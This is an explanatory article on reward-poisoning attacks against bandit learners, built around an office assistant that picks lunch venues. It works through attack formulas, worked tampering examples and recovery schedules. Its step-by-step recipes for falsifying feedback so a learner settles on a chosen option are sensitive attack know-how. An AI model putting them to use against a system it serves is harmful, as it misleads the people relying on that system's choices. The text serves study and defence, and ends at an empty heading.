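# Reward poisoning and strategic manipulation of bandit learners that aggregate preferences

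## How a bandit learns preferences, and who can falsify its feedback

The multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of learning by trial and error. In each of T rounds, a learner picks one of K options, called arms, and receives a numerical reward. The learner does not find out what reward the other arms would have given in that round. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because the learner is like a gambler choosing among machines that look identical but pay differently. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives medical trials as the original application and lists many later ones, including choosing headlines for a news site, placing advertisements and recommending films or restaurants.

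In many of these uses, the reward is a click, rating or vote expressing what somebody wants. A bandit algorithm that learns from such feedback is a bandit preference learner, and the people or organisations it should serve are its stakeholders. Reward poisoning means changing or adding feedback so that the learner forms false estimates of the arms. An attacker is anyone who does this, whether an outsider or a stakeholder.

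Most of what follows uses the example of an office software assistant that picks one of three lunch venues each day for ten people. After lunch, each person reports a rating from 0 to 1, and the average of the ten ratings is the reward. The true mean rewards are 0.7 for venue A, 0.6 for venue B and 0.4 for venue C. The daily average varies around the venue's mean with a standard deviation of 0.1, because the food and people's moods change from day to day. The assistant starts without any of these numbers.

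### Exploration, exploitation and regret

Each day, the assistant can exploit, which means going to the venue with the best record so far, or explore, which means trying a venue to learn about it. Exploring can lose reward, since a day at C gives the office 0.3 less reward on average than a day at A. This difference between two true means is called a gap. Exploiting can also lose reward, though less visibly, because an assistant that always went to B would never find out that A is better.

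Regret measures the learner's total loss over T rounds. It is T times the best arm's true mean, minus the sum of the true means of the arms the learner picked. Because regret uses only true means, a lucky day at C does not reduce it. An assistant that picked venues at random would lose 0.133 a day on average (the mean of 0, 0.1 and 0.3), or about 133 over 1,000 days.

A greedy assistant tries each venue once and then always takes the one with the highest average. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) explains that this rule fails because the best arm can do badly on its first trial and never get a second. Suppose A scores 0.55 on its first day and B scores 0.62. The assistant goes back to B, whose average settles near 0.6 and stays above 0.55, while A's record never changes because nobody eats there any more. Regret then grows by 0.1 a day indefinitely. With normally distributed noise,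 A's first score falls below 0.6 about one time in six.

### The selection rules

To fix this fault, the ε-greedy rule picks an arm uniformly at random with probability ε_t in round t, and otherwise picks the arm with the highest average so far. The sequence ε_t is called the exploration schedule. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) point out in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* that if ε is constant, the learner keeps losing reward to exploration at the same rate long after it has learned enough. With ε fixed at 0.1, the office loses at least 13 over 1,000 days and at least 133 over 10,000.

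The usual remedy is a schedule that decays like 1/t:

ε_t = min{1, cK/t}, with c a positive constant.

For the three venues and c = 1, the assistant picks at random on each of the first three days, with probability 0.1 on day 30, and with probability 0.01 on day 300. On average, it picks at random on about 20 of the first 1,000 days and only about 27 of the first 10,000, because the sum of 1/t grows logarithmically.

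*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) uses this short form of the schedule. The original theorem of Auer and colleagues has cK/(d²t), where d is a number no larger than the gap between the best arm and the second best, so the c in the short form includes a factor of 1/d². Setting the schedule therefore requires knowing in advance how small that gap might be. The guarantee covers any rewards between 0 and 1, and it is conservative. With d = 0.1 and c = 5 in the original formula, the assistant would pick venues at random for 1,500 days. In simulations on seven test problems, Auer and colleagues found that a well-tuned ε-greedy learner nearly always did best, but that no single c worked reasonably well on all seven and that performance fell off quickly when c was poorly chosen.

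UCB, short for upper confidence bound, explores without dice. The learner tries each arm once, and from then on picks the arm with the highest sum of its average so far and an allowance for uncertainty. In the version that Jun and colleagues attack, the learner picks the arm i that maximises

(average reward of arm i) + 3σ√(log t / N_i),

where N_i is the number of times it has picked arm i and σ is the noise level, here 0.1. An arm can have a high sum because it has paid well or because the learner has hardly tried it, and Slivkins remarks that either is a good reason to pick it.

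Suppose that after 99 days the assistant has chosen A 84 times, B 12 times and C 3 times, and that the averages equal the true means. The allowances are about 0.07, 0.19 and 0.37, and the sums are 0.77, 0.79 and 0.77. On day 100 the office eats at B because B has the highest sum. That visit shrinks B's allowance, and A soon has the highest sum again.

Thompson sampling, the third popular rule, keeps a probability distribution over each arm's mean reward. In every round, it draws one value from each distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) notes that each arm's chance of being picked then equals the current probability that it is the best arm.

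### Why log T counts as good

UCB stops choosing venue B once B's allowance has shrunk to roughly the size of its gap from A, which takes about 9σ² log T / 0.1² visits, or 62 in 1,000 days. The same calculation gives seven visits for C. The total regret is then about 8 after 1,000 days and about 11 after 10,000, compared with 133 and 1,333 for random picking. A learner whose regret grows like log T never stops making mistakes, but it makes them less and less often, and its average loss per day goes to zero.

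The logarithm arises because a learner that wrongly gives up on the best arm can lose something in every remaining round, so it must keep the probability of that error to around 1/T. The probability of mistaking the worse of two arms for the better falls exponentially with the number of trials, so getting it down to 1/T takes a number of trials proportional to log T.

Lai and Robbins proved in 1985, as Auer and colleagues recount, that any learner that does well on every problem of this kind must try an inferior arm a number of times that grows at least like log T. For venue B with normal noise, their bound is 2 log T, or about 14 visits in 1,000 days. Auer and colleagues proved that UCB1, a simple version of the UCB rule for rewards between 0 and 1, achieves logarithmic regret after any number of rounds without knowing the gaps in advance. The constant in front of the logarithm depends on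 the gaps and can be large when two arms are close. Slivkins also proves a lower bound for the worst case. For every learner and every T, there is some set of arms on which the regret is at least of order √(KT).

### When the rewards are people's ratings

When an office of ten people chooses one lunch, each person gets a different reward from that choice. Current work represents such problems as a table of mean rewards, with a row for each person and a column for each arm, as *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) does. *An Efficient Algorithm for Fair Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandit with Low Regret* (2022) also uses one arm for everybody, with individual rewards between 0 and 1.

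Somebody has to choose how to combine the rows. The 2022 paper multiplies people's expected rewards together, a measure called Nash social welfare. The 2026 paper also applies Nash welfare to "decision shares". A person's share is the total probability that the learner gives to that person's favourite arms. The office takes the plain average, which can hide disagreement. A's 0.7 could come from ten people who each rate it 0.7, or from seven who rate it 1 and three who rate it 0 because they cannot eat there. In the second case, going to A every day would have a Nash welfare of zero. The average is still the easiest rule to start from when studying manipulation, because each person's weight is clear. One rating out of ten can move the reward by at most 0.1.

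Ratings also differ from other rewards in a way that no combining rule removes. A clinic that tests a drug against fever can check a patient's account with a thermometer. The office has only the reports. Someone who gives A a zero every day because they detest it, and someone who gives A a zero every day because they would like to eat at B, produce exactly the same data. A statistical filter might catch a rating that jumps about, but a steady lie looks like a firm preference. (If people said only which of two venues they preferred, the office would need a different kind of learner, a dueling bandit, and the same difficulty would arise.)

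The proofs of logarithmic regret assume that each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution and reach the learner intact. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) criticises a similar assumption in methods that infer people's goals from their behaviour, namely that this behaviour truly represents what people want. The assumption is reasonable with one user, who has the same aim as the machine. But when a machine acts for several people with different tastes, each of them may gain by misleading it.

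Bandit learners have the added weakness that their choices determine what evidence they get. If false ratings make A look poor, the assistant chooses A less often and collects fewer honest ratings that could correct the error. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) observe in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* that UCB and similar algorithms base most of their decisions on a few early observations, and that corrupting these can be enough to mislead them.

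### Three manipulators

What an attacker can achieve depends mainly on which numbers they can alter. Researchers have studied three attacker positions, and results for one often do not hold for another.

The most powerful attacker alters rewards on their way to the learner. Jun and colleagues call her Alice. She sees which arm the learner picked and what reward it earned, subtracts any amount she likes, and passes on the result, and the learner receives no sign that she exists. Jun and colleagues argue that this set-up is realistic because large systems select arms, collect rewards and update the learner in separate modules, and someone can interfere with the data passing between them. In the office, the attacker would be someone with access to the file where the ratings arrive, who could change any venue's ratings on any day.

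A venue owner can influence only their own venue's ratings, not a rival's, and only on days when the office eats there. Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019), in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, model each arm as such an owner, with a budget for the whole period and the aim of being picked as often as possible. Their examples are restaurants that hand out discounts or free dishes, and Amazon sellers who offer coupons in return for better ratings. They count a free dessert as manipulation even if it improves the lunch and the higher rating is sincere, because the learner is meant to estimate the venue's underlying quality, which the dessert doesn't change.

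A stakeholder can misreport only their own ratings, but they can do so for all three venues, upwards or downwards, on every day of the year, without access to anybody's file. The rating scale and their share of the average limit their effect, so a colleague who would honestly have given A 0.5 can lower its reward by at most 0.05. Stakeholders also eat the lunch, so one who steers the group towards B does it for the sake of their own meals, whereas the person with the file may not care where the office goes and the owner cares only about visits. Fickinger and colleagues study participants with this sort of motive.

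### Cost, budget and success

The target arm is the inferior arm that the attacker wants the learner to pick, for instance C. The attack cost is the sum of the absolute changes the attacker makes to the feedback over all rounds. Lowering the day's average by 0.2 on each of 50 days gives an attack cost of 10.

Defenders usually ask how much falsification a learner can withstand. They assume a corruption budget C (unrelated to the venue C), which limits the total change over all rounds. In the corruption model of Lykouris and colleagues, this total is the sum of the largest change to any arm in each round, whether or not the learner picks that arm. The adversary knows the probability that the learner will pick each arm, but has to fix the changes before the pick. In the attack model of Jun and colleagues, the attacker sees the pick first, and only changes to rewards that the learner receives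 count towards the total. Someone who lowers A's reward by 0.2 every day for 50 days, during which the assistant chooses A 25 times, uses up 10 in the corruption model and 5 in the attack model. The order of moves gives UCB no protection, because UCB is deterministic and the adversary can work out the next pick beforehand. The order can matter a great deal when the learner randomises.

An attack succeeds if it meets two conditions as the number of rounds T grows. The learner must pick the target in all but a vanishing share of rounds, which Jun and colleagues write as T − o(T) picks, and the attacker's total change to the ratings must also be a vanishing share of T. The second condition is needed because anyone able to rewrite every rating could install any venue they pleased. Although the two conditions together are demanding, Jun and colleagues show that an attacker who alters ratings in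 transit can meet them against both ε-greedy and UCB with a total change of order log T.

Both conditions concern the long run, which some applications reach much sooner than others. Suppose that under an attack the office still eats somewhere other than C on 20 log T of the first T days. That is 138 of the first 1,000 days (14 per cent), but 230 of the first 100,000 (0.2 per cent). An office would need four centuries of working days to reach 100,000 lunches, while a busy website can get through as many rounds in an afternoon. Real manipulators may also be content with less than success in this sense. The owner in Feng and colleagues' model just wants more visits, and a stakeholder gains something every day the group goes to the place that stakeholder prefers.

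After a successful attack, the learner's guarantee no longer holds for the people who eat the lunches. If the target is C, the true regret grows by nearly 0.3 a day indefinitely, more than twice as fast as it would if the office picked venues at random.

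## Steering the learner by lowering the rewards of rival options

An attacker who can alter ratings in transit can steer the learner toward a target arm by lowering the rewards it receives from other arms, leaving the target arm's ratings unchanged. The attacks of Jun and colleagues work this way, which keeps the total change to the rewards to order log T even though their attacker, Alice, does not know any arm's true mean. It helps to start with the easier case in which she knows the means.

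### An attacker who knows the true means

Suppose Alice wants the office to eat at venue C, whose true mean rating is 0.4. The true means of A and B are higher by 0.3 and 0.2. Whenever the assistant picks A or B, she subtracts that venue's gap plus a small margin from the day's average rating. She doesn't change the ratings on days at C. Jun and colleagues call this the oracle attack.

With a margin of 0.1, the ratings that reach the assistant average 0.3 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.4 for C. They vary from day to day exactly as honest ratings do, so the assistant faces an ordinary bandit problem in which C is the best arm. Its regret guarantee now helps Alice, because each visit to A or B adds to the regret calculated from the altered ratings. If that regret grows like log T, the number of visits to A and B can grow no faster.

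The attack cost is the number of visits to each rival times the reduction in that rival's reward, summed over the rivals. In 10,000 days, UCB visits an arm that looks 0.1 worse than the best about 83 times, so reductions of 0.4 and 0.3 give a cost of 83 × 0.4 + 83 × 0.3, or about 58. Over 1,000,000 days, the visits rise to 124 per rival and the cost to about 87.

A wider margin makes each change larger but visits to the rivals rarer. If Alice uses a margin of 0.3 instead of 0.1, UCB visits each rival only about nine times in 10,000 days, and the total change to the rewards falls to about 10. Jun and colleagues work out the best margin in their supplement, for an attacker who knows T in advance and faces a near-optimal learner such as UCB. That margin and the resulting total both grow like √(log T). A wider margin does not reduce the total against ε-greedy, because that learner visits the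 rivals at random however bad they look.

### Why raising the target costs more

Alice could instead raise C's ratings until C looked better than A. With the same margin of 0.1, she would have to add 0.4 every day the office ate at C. The attack succeeds only if the office eats there nearly every day, so over 10,000 days she would add almost 4,000 in total. That is nearly seventy times as much as she would subtract from the rivals' ratings, and the total would grow in proportion to T.

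Praising C for a few weeks and then stopping would not work either. Each honest rating of C would pull its average back towards 0.4, and the assistant would eventually return to A. A false record for A lasts much longer because A receives few honest ratings that would correct it.

The comparison assumes that Alice can push a rival's average clearly below the target's. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can only add valid ratings to the learner's records before it starts. If the target's true mean is near the bottom of the scale, the attacker has little room to push rivals below it, and about two-thirds of the smallest successful attack on UCB then consists of high ratings for the target.

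### Why a fixed reduction can fail

An attacker who doesn't know the gaps might subtract the same amount from every rival reward. Jun and colleagues prove that this succeeds only if the amount exceeds the largest gap between a rival and the target. Suppose Alice subtracts 0.25 from every rating of A and B. A then appears to average 0.45, B 0.35 and C 0.4, so the assistant settles on A. Alice subtracts 0.25 almost every day, for a total of nearly 2,500 over 10,000 days, and never gets the office to C for long.

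She could play safe by choosing a very large reduction. Jun and colleagues show that if a fixed reduction succeeds, the total subtracted from rewards is at most of order the reduction times K log T, however small the true gaps are. On a scale from 0 to 1, a reduction of 1 covers any gap likely to arise. If the assistant visits each rival 37 times, reductions of 1 would total 74, whereas reductions just above 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B would total about 19.

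Jun and colleagues ran the fixed reduction against both learners for 10,000 rounds, on two arms with a gap of 1 and noise of 0.1. With a reduction of 1.2, the learners chose the target in nearly every round. The researchers also tried a reduction of 0.8, which leaves the better arm 0.2 ahead.

### Attacking ε-greedy without knowing the means

The adaptive attack replaces the unknown means with averages that Alice keeps herself. She knows the noise level σ but doesn't need to know the exploration schedule. In exploration rounds, ε-greedy picks at random regardless of the ratings, so at best she can make it pick the target in all the remaining rounds.

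Number the arms so that the target is arm K, with N_K visits so far. Alice first needs to know how far an average of N honest rewards might lie from the true mean. Jun and colleagues use

β(N) = √( (2σ²/N) × log(π²KN² / 3δ) ),

where δ is a small probability of failure that Alice chooses. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that an average strays from its mean. The N² inside the logarithm spreads the allowed failure over all possible numbers of visits, so that with probability above 1 − δ every arm's honest average stays within β of its true mean in all rounds at once. For the office, with δ = 0.05, β is 0.33 after one visit, 0.14 after ten, 0.054 after a hundred and 0.007 after ten thousand.

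Each time the learner picks a rival, Alice makes sure that the rival's average, as the learner sees it, is no higher than

(target's average) − 2β(N_K).

Call this the ceiling. Let S be the sum of the rewards she has already passed on for rival i, r the honest reward from the present visit, and N_i the number of visits including this one. The change is

α_t = max{0, S + r − N_i × (target's average − 2β(N_K))}.

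The learner receives r − α_t. Alice sets α_t to the amount by which the rival's recorded rewards would, if she did nothing, exceed the largest total that keeps their average under the ceiling.

Suppose that on day 300 the assistant tries A at random. It has chosen A 19 times before, and the altered ratings from those visits average 0.32. C's average is 0.40 after 260 visits, for which β is about 0.036, so the ceiling on A's average is 0.329. The office rates the new meal 0.72. This would bring A's total to 19 × 0.32 + 0.72 = 6.80, but the ceiling allows only 20 × 0.329 = 6.58. Alice therefore lowers the day's rating by 0.22, and the assistant records 0.50. Although this is higher than C's average, it doesn't harm her plan because A's earlier recorded ratings were so low.

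She does not have to act again until the assistant next tries a rival. A's altered average does not change until then, so only a fall in C's average could undo her work. C averaged 0.40 on day 300, so its true mean is above 0.40 − β. Later averages of C can fall below the true mean by less than β, because β shrinks as visits accumulate. C's average therefore always stays above 0.40 − 2β, which was the ceiling. One β allows for C's average on day 300 being above its true mean, and the other allows for later averages being below it.

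The full proof is by induction on rounds. Jun and colleagues assume that the learner first tries each arm once, beginning with the target, and Alice brings each rival's average under the ceiling on its first visit. Suppose the target's average is above every rival's at the end of a round. In the next round, the learner either exploits, and picks the target, or explores. If it explores a rival, Alice resets that rival's average. If it picks the target, the argument above shows that the target stays ahead. The target therefore stays ahead in every round, as long as every honest average stays within β of its mean.

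### What the attack on ε-greedy costs

From then on, the learner picks rivals only when it explores, so the expected number of visits to each is the sum of the exploration probabilities divided by K. The total change to rival i's ratings, up to the last day on which Alice altered one, equals N_i times the difference between the rival's honest average and the ceiling. Replacing the averages by true means and allowing for the worst errors gives a bound on the total for each rival:

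(Δ_i + β(N_i) + 3β(N_K)) × N_i,

where Δ_i is the gap between rival i and the target (zero for a rival already worse than the target). With an exploration schedule of cK/t, each rival receives about c log T visits. Adding up the rivals, the cost is at most of order

(sum of the gaps to the target) × log T + σK√(log T),

if one ignores factors of log log T. The noise term grows more slowly because Alice's estimates improve with each visit, so in long runs the gaps dominate. Other schedules give other prices.

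In the office example with c = 5, the assistant picks at random on each of the first 15 days and with probability 15/t after that. Over 10,000 days it makes about 112 random picks, or about 37 each for A, B and C. Multiplying these visits by the gaps gives 37 × 0.3 for A and 37 × 0.2 for B, about 19 in all. Over 1,000,000 days, the random picks rise to about 181, or about 60 for each option, and the total rises to only about 30.

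These figures come from the leading term alone and are in points of the daily average. If Alice had to edit the ten individual ratings behind each average, the 19 would become 190. Under the full theorem with δ = 0.05, there is a probability of at least 0.9 that the office eats at C on at least 9,851 of the 10,000 days and that Alice's edits total less than 40 points. This larger bound allows for noisy ratings and for a run in which the assistant happens to explore more than usual. For 1,000,000 days, the bound on her edits is about 54 points.

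Alice does most of her work early, with about 26 of the 37 visits to each rival falling in the first 1,000 days. In the remaining 9,000 days, the assistant goes to A or B at random only about 23 times. That is less than once a year if the office eats lunch together 250 days a year. On all the other days the ratings are honest.

An attack with a leading cost of 19 makes the ten people lose almost 3,000 points of true reward compared with eating at A every day. The loss doesn't show in the assistant's records, which end with an average of about 0.40 for C and just under 0.39 for A and B. Anyone who reads them will conclude that the three venues are nearly equal and that C is slightly the best. Jun and colleagues point to the same danger in clinical trials, where an attacker could send most patients to one treatment and also mislead the researchers about whether it works.

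### Attacking UCB

Against UCB, Alice adds a further margin, Δ_0, to the target's slight lead in average reward, because the lead must also outweigh the allowance UCB makes for uncertainty about the rival.

She leaves the first K rounds alone, while UCB tries each arm once. After that, whenever UCB picks a rival, she makes the smallest change that brings the rival's average down to at most

(target's average) − 2β(N_K) − Δ_0.

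Suppose UCB picks the rival again in round t. The 2β covers any later fall in the target's average, as it does against ε-greedy, so the rival's average is still at least Δ_0 below the target's. The rival's allowance must make up this difference, so 3σ√(log t / N_i) is greater than Δ_0, where N_i is the number of earlier times UCB picked the rival. It follows that N_i is less than 9σ² log t / Δ_0². Once N_i reaches this limit, UCB cannot pick the rival again until log t has grown enough to raise the limit above N_i.

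Jun and colleagues state the result as two bounds that hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, for δ up to 1/2 and T at least 2K. Write M for 2 + (9σ²/Δ_0²) log T, the most often that UCB can pick any one rival. Then UCB picks the target in at least

T − (K − 1)M

rounds, and the attack cost is at most

M × (sum over rivals of Δ_i + Δ_0) + σ(K − 1) × √( 32M × log(π²KM² / 3δ) ).

The first part of the total reduction is the number of visits times the reduction per visit, as in the oracle attack, but with Δ_0 replacing the oracle's margin. The second part accounts for noise in the averages. For the office, with C as the target and δ = 0.05, the bounds are as follows.

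| Days | Δ_0 | Most days spent at A or B | Highest attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 170 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 22 | 24 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 253 | 138 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 32 | 32 |

The larger margin is better on both measures here because it reduces the number of visits far more than it enlarges each change. This holds up to a Δ_0 of around σ√(log T), which for the office is 0.30 over 10,000 days and 0.37 over 1,000,000. Beyond that point, UCB hardly visits the rivals, and a larger margin only makes the few remaining changes bigger.

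An attacker who knows T can set Δ_0 to σ√(log T) from the start. M is then 11 for any T, because the log T in the numerator cancels the one in Δ_0². Each rival needs at most 11 visits, and only the size of the reductions grows with T. The attack cost is of order Kσ√(log T), ignoring log log factors, and the part that grows with T does not depend on the gaps. Up to those factors, this equals the cost of the oracle attack with its best margin, so an attacker who knows T loses almost nothing by not knowing the true means.

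If the attacker does not know T, she can fix Δ_0 at about the noise level, which requires a total change to the rewards of order (sum of the gaps) × log T + σK log T. This is slightly worse for her than against ε-greedy, where the noise term has a factor of only √(log T). *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) describes a different attack on UCB that requires a total change of about √(log T), and proves the first lower bound on the total change any such attack needs.

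### The simulations

Jun and colleagues tested both attacks on problems with two arms and normally distributed rewards, with the worse arm as the target. They ran 1,000 trials of 100,000 rounds against ε-greedy, which explored with probability 1/t in round t. The average attack cost grew in proportion to log t, and faster when the gap between the arms was larger, as the theory predicts. When they fixed the gap at 1 and varied the noise, the cost grew more like √(log T) at first and like log T later. This shift came later when the noise was greater.

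The clearest result is for a gap of 0.1 and noise of 0.1, where ε-greedy chose the target in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds with Alice's attack and in 6 without it. Under attack, the better arm received only the few exploratory picks that the worse arm would otherwise have received. An exploration schedule of 1/t makes about ten random picks in 10,000 rounds, split about evenly between the two arms.

Jun and colleagues attacked UCB in 100 trials of 10,000,000 rounds. UCB chose the target in all but 2 rounds under attack, and in 156 rounds without it. The theorem gives a much weaker guarantee. With σ and Δ_0 both at 0.1, for example, it allows up to 147 visits to the rival. One reason for the difference is that the proof reserves the whole 2β margin for unlucky draws, while in an ordinary run most of that margin remains and lowers the rival's average further. The cost curves jump near the beginning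 and grow slowly afterwards. Jun and colleagues explain that the first changes lower the rival's average so much that UCB prefers the target for many rounds.

These experiments check the mathematics on simulated rewards that meet its assumptions. They do not involve a deployed system or any attempt to catch the attacker.

### Ratings below zero

The theorems don't limit the size of a single change, and early changes can be so large that a simple range check on the ratings would reject them. Suppose the ε-greedy assistant picks C on the first day and A on the second, and the office rates them 0.4 and 0.7. After one visit to C, 2β is 0.65, so A's average can be at most −0.25. Alice must therefore report that ten people using a scale from 0 to 1 gave A that average. Against UCB, she has to make a larger change because she leaves A's first rating of 0.7 untouched and must offset it on the second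 visit. If Δ_0 is 0.1 and the honest second rating is also 0.7, she must report −1.4.

Jun and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that bounded or discrete rewards need a new analysis. How much it matters depends on the learner and the target. In the ε-greedy example, the difficulty passes after five visits to C, when the ceiling rises just above zero and Alice can meet it with ratings that the scale allows. Reporting zeros for A and B until then would probably lose her very little, because with c = 5 the assistant picks at random for the first fifteen days anyway. A target with a true mean of 0.05 would leave her far less room.

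She also needs access to the ratings in every round, because she cannot know when the learner will next try a rival. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, object to both assumptions and show that suppressing the rivals still works for an attacker who can only add a limited number of fake ratings within the scale.

The attacker also risks detection. In the lunch example, A's reported ratings start at or below zero and later climb to around 0.5, although the restaurant hasn't changed. A test of whether an arm's rewards all seem to come from one distribution could detect this. Wang, Wang and Wang, in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, built such a test and found that it easily detects most existing reward-poisoning attacks because they change the rewards aggressively.

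## How the exploration schedule sets the price of an attack and the time to recover

Under a successful attack on ε-greedy, the assistant visits A and B only when it explores, so the exploration schedule determines what Alice has to spend. Without its noise terms, the bound that Jun and colleagues prove on the attack cost is

(sum of ε_t / K) × (sum of the gaps between the rivals and the target).

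The first factor is the expected number of visits to each rival. Exploration also costs the office something when nobody is attacking, because some of the random picks land on B and C. That loss is

(sum of ε_t / K) × (sum of the gaps between the best arm and the others).

Both formulas have the same first factor. In the lunch example, the gaps to C add up to 0.5 and the gaps to A add up to 0.4, so the attack cost is 1.25 times the honest exploration loss under every schedule. A schedule that doubles the attack cost therefore doubles the honest exploration loss too. Over 10,000 days, three schedules compare as follows.

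| ε_t | Random picks | Attack cost | Honest exploration loss | Days at C under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15/t (at most 1) | 112 | 19 | 15 | 9,925 |
| t^(−1/3) | 695 | 116 | 93 | 9,536 |
| constant 0.1 | 1,000 | 167 | 133 | 9,333 |

These figures, in points of the daily average, are calculated from the two formulas. They have not been tested in an experiment, and they ignore noise. The full bound of Jun and colleagues accounts for noise and rises from 40 points for 15/t to 175 for t^(−1/3) and 240 for a constant 0.1.

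The additional exploration barely helps an honest learner, because after 37 visits to B the standard error of B's average is already below 0.02, which is small compared with the 0.1 gap between A and B. Some guarantees nevertheless require more exploration than 15/t. Feng and colleagues' regret bound for ε-greedy uses a c of at least 20, which over 10,000 days would raise the attack cost to about 61 and the honest loss to about 49.

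Exploration deters Alice even less when her target is B. She then has to lower only A, and only by 0.1, because C is already worse than B. To leading order, her reductions total about 4 points under 15/t and 33 under a constant 0.1. If the office switched from 15/t to 0.1, it would lose another 118 points to add about 30 to the total reduction Alice needs.

An attacker cannot avoid this much tampering by adding ratings for the rivals, the method Zeng and colleagues use in *Beyond Reward Suppression* to make UCB explore them less. Other methods would not need much less tampering either. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* sketches a proof that, for two arms and a schedule of cK/t, any successful attack must change the ratings by a total of at least order the gap times log T. The attacker in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2019), who falsifies a stored set of ratings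 before ε-greedy's next pick, can ignore the schedule, as Alice does.

### What a fixed budget buys

More exploration shortens the period for which an attacker can afford to continue. Suppose Alice can change ratings by 19 points in total. Against 15/t, this lasts for 10,000 days. Against a constant 0.1, she spends about 0.017 a day and runs out after about 1,140 days. She runs out after only 670 days against t^(−1/3), which explores more than 0.1 for almost the whole of the first 1,000 days. (Again, this is arithmetic from the leading term.)

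With a constant exploration rate, the attack fails by the formal definition of success, because its cost grows in proportion to T and the assistant keeps going to A or B on one day in fifteen. People would still eat at C on the other fourteen days, so this formal failure would help them little. Regret also grows in proportion to T when the feedback is honest.

Zeng and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on fake ratings, prove that if a learner picks each inferior-looking arm in only a vanishing share of rounds, an attacker who times the fake ratings well can steer it with an attack cost that is also a vanishing share of T. The result covers UCB, Thompson sampling and ε-greedy with a decaying schedule. This trade-off is hard to escape because a learner must pick inferior-looking arms that rarely to have low regret.

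### After the attacker leaves

Suppose Alice stops on day t_0. All new ratings are honest, but the assistant still averages them with the false ones, and still goes to C whenever it exploits. Under a schedule of cK/t, the expected number of new visits to A by day t is the sum of c/s over the days s in between, or about c × ln(t/t_0). Collecting n honest ratings therefore takes until about

t = t_0 × e^(n/c).

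The number A needs depends on how bad its record is. Suppose it has 37 ratings averaging 0.35. After n honest ratings of 0.7, its average passes C's 0.4 when

37 × 0.35 + 0.7n > 0.4 × (37 + n).

This requires n to be above 6.2, so A needs seven honest ratings. With c = 5, collecting them takes until about 4 times t_0. If Alice stopped on day 10,000, the office would wait until about day 40,600, another 122 years at 250 lunches a year. Because the visits are random, the office would need to wait until about 8 times t_0 to be 90 per cent sure of having seven. The schedule in the simulations of Jun and colleagues explores even less. With two arms and ε_t = 1/t, c is 0.5, and even one honest rating is not expected until 7.4 times t_0.

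The adaptive attack leaves A's average just under 0.39. Two honest ratings would then be enough for A to recover, which would take until about 1.5 times t_0. But Alice needs less than 2 additional points to lower the average to 0.35, so she can slow the recovery with little extra manipulation.

Alice can also subtract enough points in advance for the attack to continue after she leaves. Between day 10,000 and day 1,000,000, the 15/t schedule sends the office to each venue about 23 times. Honest ratings from those visits would add 6.9 points more to A's total, and 4.6 more to B's, than ratings averaging 0.4 would. If Alice subtracts another 11.5 points to offset this before she leaves, C stays ahead throughout, apart from noise. She would have subtracted the same amount by staying. Zeng and colleagues use this idea to calculate how many fake ratings an attacker must add. These must outweigh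 every honest rating the rival might still receive by round T. For ε-greedy, they bound the number of those honest ratings by the expected number of exploratory visits plus an allowance for chance.

With ε constant at 0.1, A receives an honest rating every 30 days on average, so it would collect about seven in 210 days, whatever the value of t_0. However, the constant rate would also have given Alice more ratings to falsify. The next table assumes that A's average is 0.35 on day 10,000 under each schedule.

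| ε_t | Ratings of A on day 10,000 | Honest ratings needed | Further days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15/t | 37 | 7 | 30,600 |
| t^(−1/3) | 232 | 39 | 2,600 |
| constant 0.1 | 333 | 56 | 1,680 |

A slower decay shortens the wait far more than a larger constant c does. If the office doubled c from 5 to 10, A would have 68 ratings to outweigh instead of 37. It would need twelve honest ratings to do so, and collecting them would take until 3.3 times t_0.

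The office may also recover to the wrong venue. If B too has 37 ratings averaging 0.35, it needs ten honest ratings to pass C. If every honest rating equals its venue's mean, B has about a 23 per cent chance of getting its ten before A gets the seven it needs. The assistant then goes to B nearly every day, and B's average climbs towards 0.6. To pass B, A needs 93 honest ratings, which would take more than a hundred million times t_0 under the 15/t schedule. Until then, the assistant keeps favouring B over A, the best venue, even though its estimates of B and C are accurate and its new ratings are all honest.

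UCB can be even slower. If A has 11 ratings and its average is below C's by 2β plus 0.3, UCB will not choose A again before about day 60,000, according to a bound that Zeng and colleagues prove. Some learners permanently drop arms that look bad, and *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) reports that a small amount of corruption can make such a learner drop the best arm.

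### A floor under the exploration rate

The office could keep the 15/t schedule but never let ε_t fall below 0.01, a floor that takes effect on day 1,500. Over 10,000 days, the floor raises the honest exploration loss from 15 to about 22 and the attack cost from 19 to about 28. The deterrent is still weak, but recovery is much faster. If Alice stops on day 10,000 with A's average at 0.35, A has about 56 ratings and needs ten honest ones to recover, which arrive in about 3,000 days instead of 30,600. The floor seems worthwhile for an office that expects to share a few thousand lunches.

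On a website with many more rounds, the floor would sacrifice a lot of reward. Over 1,000,000 rounds, the exploration loss is about 1,340 with the floor and 24 without it. Zeng and colleagues note a similar drawback in a published defence that smooths the learner's choices, which loses reward in proportion to the number of rounds, T, even when nobody attacks.

They also observe that honest feedback on arms the learner didn't choose can dilute false ratings, as when somebody in the office eats at A at the weekend and rates it. A steady supply of such ratings can make the attacker's cost grow in proportion to T, without the group giving up any lunches. This assumes that the attacker can only add ratings. Alice can alter any rating in the file, so she could alter these too, although each one would add to her cost.

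### Restarts and discounting

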